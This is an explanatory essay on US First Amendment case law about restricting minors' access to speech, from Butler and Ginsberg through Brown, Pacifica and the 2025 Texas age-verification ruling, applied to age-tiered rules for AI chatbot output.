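# Stricter AI output rules for minors: what the case law on child protection and adult speech supports

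## What is an age-tiered output rule, and which legal tests bear on it?

An age-tiered output rule makes an AI system answer the same request differently depending on the user's presumed age. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman (2025), chief executive of the US company OpenAI, wrote that its chatbot, ChatGPT, should help an adult write a short story in which a character dies by suicide. It should refuse to help a 15-year-old with the same request, even though the story is fictional. Altman also said that adults who ask for flirtatious talk can have it, but teenagers cannot.

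An age-tiered output rule needs an age cutoff, a way to tell which side of it a user is on, and a list of what changes. OpenAI sets the cutoff at 18. Under *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), it moves people into the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the areas that change, which include self-harm, sexualized roleplay, dangerous activities and body image. The stricter rules for users treated as under 18 make up a teen tier.

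A legislature can set each part of an age-tiered output rule independently. For example, it could put the age line at 16, require a passport as proof of age, and change only one item on the list. Courts have also considered separately whether a state may keep something from children and what adults must go through so that it can.

### Two kinds of error

No method of determining age is perfect, so every age-tiered rule treats some minors as adults and some adults as minors.

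The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, repeatedly found that ChatGPT treated self-declared minors as adults. Testers registered accounts as adults, used them over many days and told the chatbot that they were 13. It acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI's stated policy is to err in the other direction, applying the teen tier when it is not confident of a user's age. Adults placed there by mistake must prove their age or lose some answers. Altman conceded that asking for an identity document compromises adults' privacy but judged the compromise worthwhile.

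For any given method of identifying minors, missing fewer minors means flagging more adults, and vice versa, though a better method can reduce both errors. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly flags 90 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 900 adults, or 90 people, so half of the teen tier consists of adults. If the company lowers the score at which it treats someone as a minor, the system catches 95 minors but flags 180 adults. Five more minors get the protection, and ninety more adults get the restriction. Real figures will differ, but where adults greatly outnumber minors, even a small error rate among adults puts many of them in the tier.

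Even with perfect age checks, the system may refuse a 15-year-old something that 15-year-olds have a right to read, because the list of restricted content is too broad. This and the misclassified adult are both cases of overblocking, meaning that the rule withholds speech from someone entitled to receive it.

### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states, but not companies. If OpenAI refuses to write the story for a 15-year-old or a 50-year-old, the user has no First Amendment claim against it.

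Companies can invoke the First Amendment themselves. Florida and Texas passed laws to stop social media companies from moderating political content, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court explained that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be its own protected expression. It is harder to say whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech in this sense, and courts have only begun to address the question.

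The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, and governments can generally ban them. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Almost everything else is protected, including much that many parents would rather their children did not see, such as nudity, swearing, gore or a story about a suicide. Obscenity is a narrow category of patently offensive depictions of sexual conduct that, among other things, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Sexual material can also be obscene for minors but protected for adults, and in that one area the Court has let legislatures draw the boundary of protected speech differently by age.

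When a law restricts protected speech, courts are much more suspicious of it if it is content-based than if it is content-neutral, because a government that can choose which topics to restrict can also use that power to remove ideas it dislikes from public debate. A content-based law applies because of what the speech communicates, such as its topic or message. A statute forbidding chatbots to discuss self-harm with under-18s would be content-based. A content-neutral law regulates something else about the speech, typically its time, place or manner. A statute closing all chatbots to under-18s after midnight, whatever the conversation was about, would at least look content-neutral.

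### The three levels of scrutiny

After classifying the speech and the law, a court chooses a test. US lawyers call these tests levels of scrutiny, and each sets how strong the government's justification must be.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. The law must be the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest, so it fails if the state could achieve that interest as well while restricting speech less. This is the usual test for content-based laws. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied it to a California law that prohibited the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) recounts that California had echoed the wording of laws on material that is obscene for minors. The Court rejected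 the analogy because speech about violence is not obscene, and it struck the law down.

Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it can pass even if a less restrictive option exists. Courts apply this test to content-neutral laws and often to laws that burden speech only incidentally. In the classic example, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld a ban on destroying draft cards. The ban prevented people from burning their cards in protest, but the cards were government documents that proved registration, and destroying one was not itself protected activity. In 2025 the Court held that the Texas age check also burdens speech only incidentally.

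Rational-basis review is the easiest test, and every law has to pass it. A law passes if there is any conceivable reasonable ground for it. The Supreme Court used this test in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), when it reviewed a conviction for selling a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old. Because minors had no constitutional right to buy material that was obscene for them, New York needed only a rational reason for its law, and the Court upheld the conviction.

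### Why the choice of test usually settles the case

Courts applied all three tests to the same Texas law. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied rational-basis review and allowed them. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

The two courts reached different results partly because their tests treat alternatives differently. The trial court thought Texas could instead encourage parents to install filtering software on their children's devices. That was a serious problem under strict scrutiny, which required Texas to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The Supreme Court upheld the law even assuming that filters were equally effective or better, because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to pick the least restrictive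 option.

The tests also treat doubtful evidence differently. In *Ginsberg* the Court said it was "very doubtful" that New York's finding about the harm of sexual material to young people expressed an accepted scientific fact, but it upheld the law. In the video game case, under strict scrutiny, it would not defer to California's view of competing psychological studies. A law passed before the research is in can therefore be struck down under strict scrutiny, even though the same weak evidence might hardly matter under the test in *Ginsberg*.

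Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. According to the majority in the Texas case, the Court has only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and survived it. That law banned material support for foreign terrorist organizations, and the Court gave unusual deference to the executive on national security. In a 2015 case that comes close to being a second, five justices agreed that a ban on judicial candidates personally soliciting campaign money survived strict scrutiny, but only four of them thought the test applied.

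Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters in the Texas case, called strict scrutiny "highly rigorous but not fatal". She thought an age-check law like Texas's might well pass if the state had no less restrictive way to protect children. The majority replied that strict scrutiny is effective only if it is nearly always fatal, and is therefore the wrong test for traditional and widely accepted rules such as checking a customer's age in a shop. The majority's view fits the outcomes of past cases better, but Kagan is right that a state can in principle satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that its law is necessary.

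Litigants therefore spend much of their effort arguing over how to classify a law. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counselor whose counseling consisted only of talk challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for young people, meaning treatment intended to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts classed the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. As *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains, they therefore applied minimal scrutiny, and the ban survived. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, finding that the ban discriminated by viewpoint as applied to her, and sent the case back for strict scrutiny. The legal news site SCOTUSblog reported that the justices also strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

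### What a ruling leaves undecided

A headline that a court "upheld" or "blocked" a law can mean several things, depending on what the challenger asked for and what stage the case had reached.

A facial challenge asks the court to strike down a law as a whole. In speech cases the challenger must show that the law's unlawful applications substantially outweigh its lawful ones, so a law that survives may still be unconstitutional in some of its uses. The parties in the Texas case disagreed about whether a covered website could check ages for its sexual material alone or had to do so for everything it published. The Court did not decide that question. Even if the law required checks for everything and that was unconstitutional, the challengers had not shown that enough websites would separate their content if they could. A particular website could still bring an as-applied challenge, which tests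 a law against one party's circumstances. The Colorado counselor won this kind of challenge, so the ruling covered talk therapy like hers and did not strike down the whole statute.

Facial challenges can also take years. In 2024, the Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas moderation cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined the laws' full scope. Two years later, a judge described Florida's law as "literally impossible" to obey, and the case was still heading for trial, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026), a technology blog post openly critical of the outcome.

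A preliminary injunction stops enforcement of a law while a case continues. To grant one, the judge predicts who is likely to win but does not finally decide the case. Virginia's law limiting under-16s to one hour of social media a day by default took effect on January 1, 2026, and a federal judge blocked it on February 27. Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, notes that the order neither repealed the law nor settled whether it was constitutional. An injunction may also cover only part of a law. In Nebraska, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026), a judge blocked age verification and parental consent requirements for social media but left in force a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a minor's account.

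A challenger who is likely to win does not always get an injunction, because the judge also weighs other factors, above all whether the challenger would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. In a speech case that went against Elon Musk, reported in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the judge treated a delay of almost three months in suing as evidence against irreparable harm. Refusal of an injunction for lack of irreparable harm is weak evidence about whether the law is valid.

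In 2004, in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court left in place a preliminary injunction against a federal law on online material harmful to minors. The websites challenging Texas's law relied on that decision as a guide to all later laws of this kind. In 2025, the majority answered that the earlier Court had reviewed a preliminary order on a factual record more than five years old, and had not meant to rule definitively on the federal law.

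### Required, chosen and wise

A state law requiring chatbots to refuse the suicide story to a 15-year-old would restrict speech because of its subject, and that subject falls outside the traditional categories of unprotected speech. If a court regarded the chatbot's answers as protected speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the state would probably lose.

The First Amendment does not stop OpenAI from refusing the story on its own initiative, whether the user is a minor or an adult, and the company needs no compelling interest or evidence of harm. If a statute compels the refusal, however, the statute has to pass the constitutional test.

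Neither legal answer settles whether the refusal is a good rule. When a court upholds a law on rational-basis review, it finds only that a legislature could reasonably have wanted the law. When a court strikes one down because a less restrictive means existed, the harm to children may still be real and a voluntary rule may still be sensible. A company's freedom to refuse doesn't justify refusing either, since a teenager trying to write about a friend's death loses something when the chatbot won't help. People who write these rules can still learn from the case law to ask how strong the evidence of harm is, how much adults lose, and whether something milder would work. OpenAI has good reason to answer these questions about its voluntary rules, even though no judge will ask them, because it claims more than a billion weekly users.

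## When may a state keep from minors what adults are free to read?

Michigan law in the 1950s made it a crime to sell anyone, including adults, a book with obscene or immoral language that tended to corrupt the morals of youth. A Detroit court fined a man named Butler $100 for selling such a book to an adult police officer. Michigan argued that it could shield young readers by keeping the book from the general public. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and reversed the conviction in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this was "to burn the house to roast the pig", because the law limited Michigan's adults to reading what was fit for children.

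Michigan also had a narrower statute against giving such material to children, but prosecutors had not used it against Butler. Its existence made the broad law look unnecessary. The Court did not rule on whether the narrower kind of law was constitutional until eleven years later.

### The conviction of Sam Ginsberg

Sam Ginsberg and his wife ran a stationery shop and lunch counter in Bellmore, on Long Island. On two days in October 1965, he sold a 16-year-old boy a pair of magazines with pictures of nude women. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organization, the boy's parents arranged the first sale so that Ginsberg could be prosecuted, and a police officer arranged the second. A judge convicted Ginsberg and suspended the sentence, but he could still have lost his license to run the lunch counter because of the conviction.

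New York's law prohibited knowingly selling anyone under 17 a picture of nudity, or a magazine containing one, if it was "harmful to minors". Nudity included a bare buttock or a woman's bare breast. To qualify as harmful, the material also had to appeal predominantly to minors' prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex, be patently offensive by adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and be "utterly without redeeming social importance for minors". A seller who honestly mistook a customer's age had a defense if he had made a reasonable attempt to learn it.

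When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it was undisputed that the magazines were not obscene for adults. Ginsberg did not deny that they met the statute's definition of harmful to minors, and he did not object to drawing the line at 17. Six of the nine justices rejected his one broad argument, that a citizen's freedom to read about sex cannot depend on the citizen's age.

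Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, started from the rule that obscenity is not protected speech. He then reasoned that what counts as obscene can vary with the audience, an idea the law professors Lockhart and McClure had developed in 1960 as "variable obscenity". New York could therefore judge sexual material sold to minors by its appeal to minors. Brennan also relied on *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a guardian who let a nine-year-old girl sell religious tracts on the street. In that case, the Court said that a state has more power over children's conduct than over adults' conduct.

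Brennan accepted that two interests justified the law. Parents have the main responsibility for raising children, and a legislature may pass laws that help them. New York's law fitted this purpose because it left parents free to buy the magazines for their own children. The state also has its own interest in children's welfare, partly because parents cannot always supervise them.

The evidence of harm was thin. The legislature had found that such material was a basic factor in impairing young people's moral development, but Brennan doubted the finding's scientific standing. The commentators he cited agreed that studies had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link, which was enough to uphold the law under rational-basis review.

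Brennan did quote one account of how the harm might occur. Dr. Gaylin of Columbia University's psychoanalytic clinic reported that some psychiatrists thought reading pornography was unlikely to be harmful in itself. They worried about adults openly permitting it, because a child may take permission for approval. This account was conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. If approval causes the harm, a parent who buys the magazine for a child does more harm than a shopkeeper who sells it to one, yet New York allowed parents to buy it for their children.

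Justice Abe Fortas, dissenting in *Ginsberg*, agreed that something could be obscene for a child and not for an adult. He objected that the Court had upheld a conviction without deciding whether these magazines met that description, or how much milder than ordinary obscenity such material could be. His objection was a good one, because the Court approved a formula without defining its limits, and later courts had to work them out.

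### The test for adults and the test for minors

The modern definition of obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). In the Texas age-check case of 2025, the Supreme Court combined that definition with *Ginsberg* and spelled out each part of the version for minors. Under either version, a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

| Part of the test | Obscene for everyone | Obscene for minors |
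|---|---|---|
| Prurient appeal | The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest | By contemporary community standards, the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest of minors |
| Patent offensiveness | The work shows or describes sexual conduct, as state law specifically defines it, in a patently offensive way | The work shows or describes such conduct in a way that is patently offensive for minors |
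| Lack of value | The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | The work as a whole lacks such value for minors |

The requirement in the last row is easier for a state to meet than New York's original wording, because a prosecutor now has to show only that a work has no serious value, rather than that it is utterly without social importance.

Suppose a shop sells a magazine of explicit photographs of couples having sex, with almost no text. Its appeal to the prurient interest of adults is easy to show, and it has no serious value. Whether it is patently offensive depends on local standards, and in many places a jury would find that adults tolerate such magazines. If so, the magazine is not obscene for adults, and they have a right to buy it. For a 15-year-old customer, the same photographs appeal to the prurient interest of adolescents, few communities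 think them suitable for minors, and they have no serious value for minors. The state may therefore punish the sale to the 15-year-old, but under *Butler* it may not ban the magazine for everyone to prevent that sale.

Suppose the shop also sells a sex-education book for teenagers, with drawings of intercourse and instructions for using a condom. A prosecutor might persuade a jury in a conservative town that the drawings are patently offensive for minors, but the case would fail on the other two parts of the test. Taken as a whole, the book explains sex and does not appeal to a shameful interest in it. It also has serious scientific value for minors, probably more than for adults who already know the material. The town's disapproval would not change that, because the Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that value depends on what a reasonable person would find in the work, not on local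 opinion.

The law is less clear on magazines like the ones Ginsberg sold, because they showed nudity and the second part of the modern test refers to sexual conduct. In 2025 the Court expressly left open whether a state may define sexual conduct more broadly for minors than for adults. *Ginsberg* still supports a state that wants to keep mere pin-ups from 16-year-olds, but that state's legal position is less certain than if it restricted explicit pictures of sex.

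### What minors have a right to see

Jacksonville, Florida, prohibited drive-in cinemas from showing films with bare breasts or buttocks if the screen was visible from a public street. The city defended the ordinance partly as a protection for children. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975). The ordinance covered even a film of a baby's bottom or the naked body of a war victim. The Court held that not all nudity is obscene even for minors, because obscene material has to be erotic in some significant way. This is consistent with *Ginsberg*, where the state had to show that a picture was harmful to minors as well as that it contained nudity.

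Under the general rule in *Erznoznik*, minors have significant First Amendment protection, and a government may keep protected material from them only in narrow and well-defined circumstances. If speech is not obscene for minors and no other recognized exception covers it, lawmakers may not suppress it just because they think its ideas or images unsuitable for the young.

Minors have speech rights too. In 1943 the Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969) it held that a school could not punish students for wearing black armbands against the Vietnam War. When Ginsberg's lawyers invoked the flag case, Brennan answered that New York's law did not infringe any freedom minors had, because the material was obscene for them. He declined to address minors' freedom of expression in general. *Ginsberg* therefore allows states to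 keep one kind of sexual material from minors, but it doesn't give them a general power to decide what children may read.

### Violent video games

California tried to extend the exception to violent video games. A 2005 law prohibited selling or renting minors any game in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game also met a test copied from the obscenity formula. The game had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", be patently offensive by community standards of what is suitable for minors, and lack serious value for them. Violations carried fines of up to $1,000.

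In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down California's law, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of them. A year earlier, in a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Court had held that a legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that the speech does more harm than good. Scalia said that New York had adjusted the boundary of an old category, obscenity, for children, whereas California wanted a new category that applied only to children.

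The law might have survived if the United States had a long tradition of keeping violent stories from children, but Scalia found none. In the Grimms' version of *Cinderella*, doves peck out the stepsisters' eyes, and high schools assign the *Odyssey*, in which the hero grinds a heated stake into a giant's eye. At different times, however, people had blamed dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books for juvenile crime. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told senators that Superman comics were especially harmful to children's ethical development.

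California then had to pass strict scrutiny, and its evidence was not good enough. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on the work of the psychologist Craig Anderson, and Scalia made several objections to that research:

- Nearly all of it showed correlation and not causation. Aggressive children may simply prefer violent games.
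- The effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore".
- Other media had the same effects. Anderson acknowledged finding them with Bugs Bunny cartoons, with a game rated suitable for everyone, and even when children looked at a picture of a gun.

The complaint about correlation applies to some kinds of study more than others. Researchers who assign games at random and test children minutes later can show that the game caused the difference, but a change in how children complete a partial word is not the same as hurting someone. Scalia's third objection was the most damaging to this law, because it would have held even if the effects were real. California had not restricted cartoons, which made the Court doubt that the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed. Scalia called the law "wildly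 underinclusive", meaning that it left out much of what caused the supposed problem, and thought this alone was enough to defeat it.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but on the narrower ground that its terms were too vague for a shopkeeper to know which games it covered. He reasoned that society largely agrees on which sexual material is unsuitable for children, and this agreement helps define terms like "patently offensive". There is no comparable consensus about violence, which is common in entertainment for the young. Alito also criticized the majority for assuming that a new technology is essentially the same as older ones. He thought games might come to affect players in ways that books do not, and that legislators might be better placed than judges to notice. A more precise law could have survived under his approach.

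Two justices would have upheld the law, for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas argued from history that the people who adopted the First Amendment believed parents had authority over what their children read and heard, so freedom of speech does not include a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Scalia accepted the history of parental power but denied that it lets the state act where parents have said nothing. He wrote that Thomas's view would allow a state to make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally, or to church, without a parent's prior written consent. This is a serious problem for Thomas's position, which would leave minors with almost no speech rights against a government that acts in their parents' name.

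Justice Stephen Breyer applied strict scrutiny and thought California's law passed. He considered the burden small because adults could still buy any game and parents could buy one for their child. He had collected long lists of studies on both sides, and some medical and psychological associations had warned about violent media. He thought judges were poor at settling such disputes, so he would have deferred to the legislature. Scalia replied that Breyer admitted he could not say which studies were right, and that under strict scrutiny the state loses if the evidence is uncertain. Scalia's answer is the better account of strict scrutiny, because the state no longer has to prove its case if a court defers whenever experts disagree.

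Breyer's other argument is harder to answer. Under *Ginsberg*, a state may stop a 13-year-old from buying a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but under *Brown* it may not stop the same child from buying a game in which the player ties up, tortures and kills a woman, unless perhaps she is also undressed. It is hard to believe that a rule designed from scratch to protect children would make this distinction.

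The majority attributes the difference to history. American law has long restricted minors' access to sexual material but never their access to violent material. That history gives no reason to think that the naked picture does more harm than violent material. Breyer wanted to remove the mismatch by letting states restrict more violence, but one could as easily remove it by requiring better evidence before restricting sexual material. Justice William O. Douglas went further in a 1968 dissent, reproduced by FindLaw. He argued that the First Amendment leaves no room for any government censorship of obscenity, and that if a rational belief in harm were enough to justify it, a legislature could find reasons to "protect" many groups besides children.

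### Which minor counts?

"Minors" covers a toddler and someone a day short of 18, and most laws of this kind treat them as one group. *Ginsberg* gives little guidance on this point, because the buyer was 16 and nobody challenged the age limit.

If a state bars all minors from material that is obscene for a young child, a 17-year-old may buy only what suits a seven-year-old, which would repeat Michigan's mistake on a smaller scale. If the state bars only material that is obscene even for a 17-year-old, it has to let a seven-year-old buy some things that only a near-adult could appreciate.

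Booksellers challenged a Virginia law that made it a crime for shops to display material "harmful to juveniles" where juveniles could look through it. They put in evidence sixteen books they feared the law might cover. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court asked Virginia's highest court to explain what the law meant. The Virginia court answered that none of the sixteen was harmful to juveniles, and that a work with serious value for a legitimate minority of normal, older adolescents does not lack value for juveniles as a class. A federal appeals court upheld the law under this narrow reading in 1989. Courts that considered similar laws in Georgia (1990) and Tennessee (1993) also judged a work's value by its value to a reasonable 17-year-old.

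These courts were interpreting particular state laws, and the U.S. Supreme Court has never said that the Constitution requires their reading. In the 2025 Texas case, the parties disagreed about whether the law covered only material obscene for all minors, including 17-year-olds, or anything obscene for some minor, including a toddler. The Supreme Court declined to decide, in a footnote. It doubted that the dispute mattered much, since the law reached only explicit material and could not conceivably cover a PG-13 or R-rated film. It also questioned whether toddlers, who know nothing of sex, can have a prurient interest at all. If toddlers cannot, courts might have to judge the material from an adolescent's point of view under either reading.

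The footnote helps less with the third part of the test than with the first. A 17-year-old may get a great deal from a serious novel with several very explicit scenes, while a 12-year-old sees only those scenes. Both are adolescents, so the point about toddlers doesn't settle which of them counts. Under Virginia's reading, the novel's value to the older reader protects its sale to every minor, while under the opposite reading, its lack of value to the 12-year-old keeps it from the 17-year-old too. The Court is probably right that few works have serious value for older minors but not for younger ones, but those are the works older teenagers have the best reason to want.

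A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by writing one rule for younger children and a looser one for older teenagers. The cases do not forbid this, and Alito's opinion in *Brown* lends it some support. He objected to California's law partly because it did not distinguish small children from adolescents close to adulthood.

### What each reason for treating minors differently needs

The opinions offer several reasons for restricting what minors may read, and each depends on different facts.

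Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result in *Ginsberg* but wrote separately, based his opinion on children's immature judgment. He argued that the First Amendment protects each person's freedom to choose what to read, and that this presupposes the capacity to choose. In some "precisely delineated areas" a state may decide that a child, much like a person who cannot get away from a loudspeaker, lacks that full capacity. States already keep children from marrying and voting for similar reasons.

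Stewart's comparison with the loudspeaker is weak, since the boy in *Ginsberg* walked into a shop and picked out the magazines himself. His comparison with marriage fails because marriage binds a person for years, while a reader can close a magazine, and because young people learn to judge what they read partly by reading. To rely on Stewart's argument, a state would need evidence that people of the age in question choose worse than adults do about this kind of material. Evidence about seven-year-olds would be of little use for 16-year-olds. The state would also need evidence that bad choices cause harm, because it has little reason to intervene in a poor choice of reading that hurts nobody.

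A state cannot avoid proving harm simply by invoking parental authority. A parent can forbid a magazine without such proof, but a law helps parents only if they want the help and cannot manage without it, and both are questions of fact. California lost on both in *Brown*. The games industry already had a voluntary rating system, and in 2009 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that the industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature products from children. About 20 percent of under-17s could still buy games rated for players 17 and over. Scalia did not think closing that gap was a compelling interest, and he noted that about 18 percent of retailers sold alcohol to underage customers despite a long-standing ban.

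California also had not shown that the parents of the affected children disapproved of violent games. Where parents did not disapprove, Scalia wrote, the law supported only "what the State thinks parents ought to want." He suggested in a footnote that a state might enforce prohibitions that parents have actually made, for example by requiring a concert promoter to turn away children whose parents have told the promoter to. Such a law would need no general evidence about what parents want, because it would apply only to families that asked for it.

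A legislature that defends a law on grounds of both parental authority and harm to children can weaken both arguments. California let any parent, aunt or uncle buy violent video games for a child. Scalia took this as a sign that the state did not think the games very dangerous, yet without such an exception the law would have overridden parents who had no objection. New York's law in *Ginsberg* had a similar exception, and the Court counted it in the law's favor. Much of the difference comes from the test the Court applied. The rational-basis review used in *Ginsberg* allows a law to serve two purposes imperfectly, but each imperfection counts against a law under the strict scrutiny applied to California's. Scalia's inference also seems too strong, because a legislature can believe that something is risky for children and still trust parents to make exceptions, which many rules about films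 allow.

Developmental harm is the strongest reason for restricting what minors read, and it needs the most evidence. A convincing case would show that the material causes the harm, that the harm is more than a brief change of mood, and that the material causes more of it than material the law does not restrict. It would also show that the restriction reduces the harm, which it may not do if children can easily find the same material elsewhere. *Ginsberg* allowed a state to act on the belief that sexual magazines harm 16-year-olds without requiring any of this evidence, so the decision is not evidence that they do.

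*Brown* required nearly complete proof of harm, which may be impossible to supply for some harms. No ethical researcher would randomly assign teenagers to years of material that might damage them. Evidence about slow effects on development therefore comes mostly from observational studies, where it is hard to separate a medium's effects from existing differences between the children who choose it and those who don't. A law aimed at a real harm that builds up over years could therefore fail strict scrutiny, which is a fair argument for Breyer's deference. But the same deference to Wertham's opinion of *Superman* would have let states ban the sale of the comic to children without showing that he was right.

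## Can speech be moved to hours or channels with fewer children?

A shopkeeper can refuse to sell a magazine to a 16-year-old and still sell it to an adult, but a radio station sends the same program to everyone who tunes in and cannot see who they are. US regulators therefore let broadcasters air indecent speech only late at night, when fewer children are in the audience. Indecent speech is sexual or coarse speech that falls short of obscenity, so adults have a right to hear it.

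### George Carlin on the radio

One afternoon in October 1973, the New York station WBAI played a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeatedly said words that nobody could say on the air. A father who heard it while driving with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters. He argued that minors should not be exposed to such language, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation*. The FCC imposed no fine, but it ruled the broadcast indecent and kept the complaint in the station's license file. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld that ruling 5–4.

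Under the FCC's definition, a broadcast is indecent if it depicts or describes sexual or excretory activities or organs in terms that are patently offensive by community standards for broadcasting. The obscenity test also requires that material have erotic appeal and lack serious value, but a broadcast can be indecent without meeting either requirement. Carlin's monologue was satire, and the FCC did not claim that it was obscene.

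Justice John Paul Stevens gave two reasons for protecting broadcasting less than other media. First, broadcasts are pervasive and reach people at home, where the right to be left alone is strongest, and a warning at the start does not help someone who tunes in halfway through. Second, broadcasts are uniquely accessible to children, even those too young to read. A state can order a bookshop or cinema to turn children away without affecting adults, but radio stations had no way to do this. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote the majority needed, also stressed that nobody could physically separate the adults in a broadcast audience from the children.

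Only the concern about children explains a time limit. Moving the monologue to the late evening would do little for unwilling adult listeners, because an adult who hates swearing is as likely to be startled by it at 11 p.m. as at 2 p.m.

*Pacifica* was a narrow decision. The Court reviewed one afternoon broadcast and an order that carried no penalty, and it did not approve a ban at all hours. Justice Stevens wrote that the Court was not deciding whether an occasional expletive in, for example, a televised Elizabethan comedy would justify any sanction.

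In one respect, though, *Pacifica* went further than *Ginsberg*. Carlin's monologue had no erotic appeal to children, so it was not obscene for minors. Justice Brennan, who had written *Ginsberg*, objected in dissent that the Court was for the first time letting the government keep from minors speech that the First Amendment protected even for them. He was right, and only the medium justified the exception. Later courts therefore had to decide which other media were enough like radio for the exception to apply.

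### How a midnight start became 10 p.m.

Broadcasters came to treat 10 p.m. as the start of the safe harbor, the hours when they could air indecent material. In 1987 the FCC told them to stop relying on that hour and suggested midnight instead, because significant numbers of children in some cities were still listening at 10 p.m. It also found three radio programs indecent, two of which had aired after 10 p.m. Action for Children's Television, an advocacy group, challenged the FCC in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

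In 1988 the court upheld the FCC's ruling on the morning program but threw out its rulings on the two late ones, calling the findings behind them "more ritual than real". The FCC had counted the teenagers in the whole radio audience instead of those who listened to the stations that aired the programs. It also hadn't explained why it was protecting 12-to-17-year-olds after earlier proposing to protect only children under 12.

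Two months later, Congress ordered the FCC to ban indecent broadcasts 24 hours a day. The FCC defended the ban with evidence that children listen and watch at all hours. They probably do, but banning the broadcasts for everyone on that ground would have repeated Michigan's mistake in *Butler*. In 1991 Chief Judge Mikva held that the 1988 decision settled the case, because it had required the FCC to identify some reasonable period for indecent broadcasts and a 24-hour ban left none.

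Congress tried again in 1992. Most stations would have to wait until midnight to air indecent programs, but public stations that went off the air by midnight could start at 10 p.m. The full D.C. Circuit reviewed this law in 1995 using audience figures. About 21 percent of 12-to-17-year-olds watched broadcast television between 11:00 and 11:30 p.m. The share fell to 15 percent between 11:30 p.m. and 1:00 a.m., and to under 5 percent shortly before 2:00 a.m. Far fewer young children watched that late, with 6 percent of 2-to-11-year-olds in New York watching between 11:00 and 11:30 on weeknights. At midnight, about 15 percent of adults in Chicago and 18 percent in Washington were watching.

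Teenagers seem to have been about as likely as adults to be watching television around midnight, though the comparison is rough because the figures for teenagers are national and those for adults are local. A midnight start would not have separated the two groups. It would have protected teenagers mainly by moving indecent programs to a time when most people of any age weren't watching.

In *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Buckley wrote for seven of the eleven judges that a midnight start for indecent broadcasts would be constitutional if it applied to every station. He said he was applying strict scrutiny, but he applied it leniently, treating the choice between 10 p.m. and midnight as a difference of degree that judges should leave to Congress as long as some evidence supported it. Adults could find indecent material elsewhere, such as on pay-per-view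 cable and rented videos, and he thought their "marginal convenience" should yield to the needs of the young.

The challengers argued that nobody had shown that indecent broadcasts harm children, and that parents could supervise their children in the evening. On supervision, Buckley cited a survey in which 54 percent of 750 children had a television in their own room. He also quoted Action for Children's Television itself, which had told the FCC in 1974 that even attentive parents could not really control what their children watched. On harm, he replied, relying partly on *Ginsberg*, that the Supreme Court had never required scientific proof. But *Ginsberg* had used rational-basis review, and this reasoning has looked weak since *Brown*.

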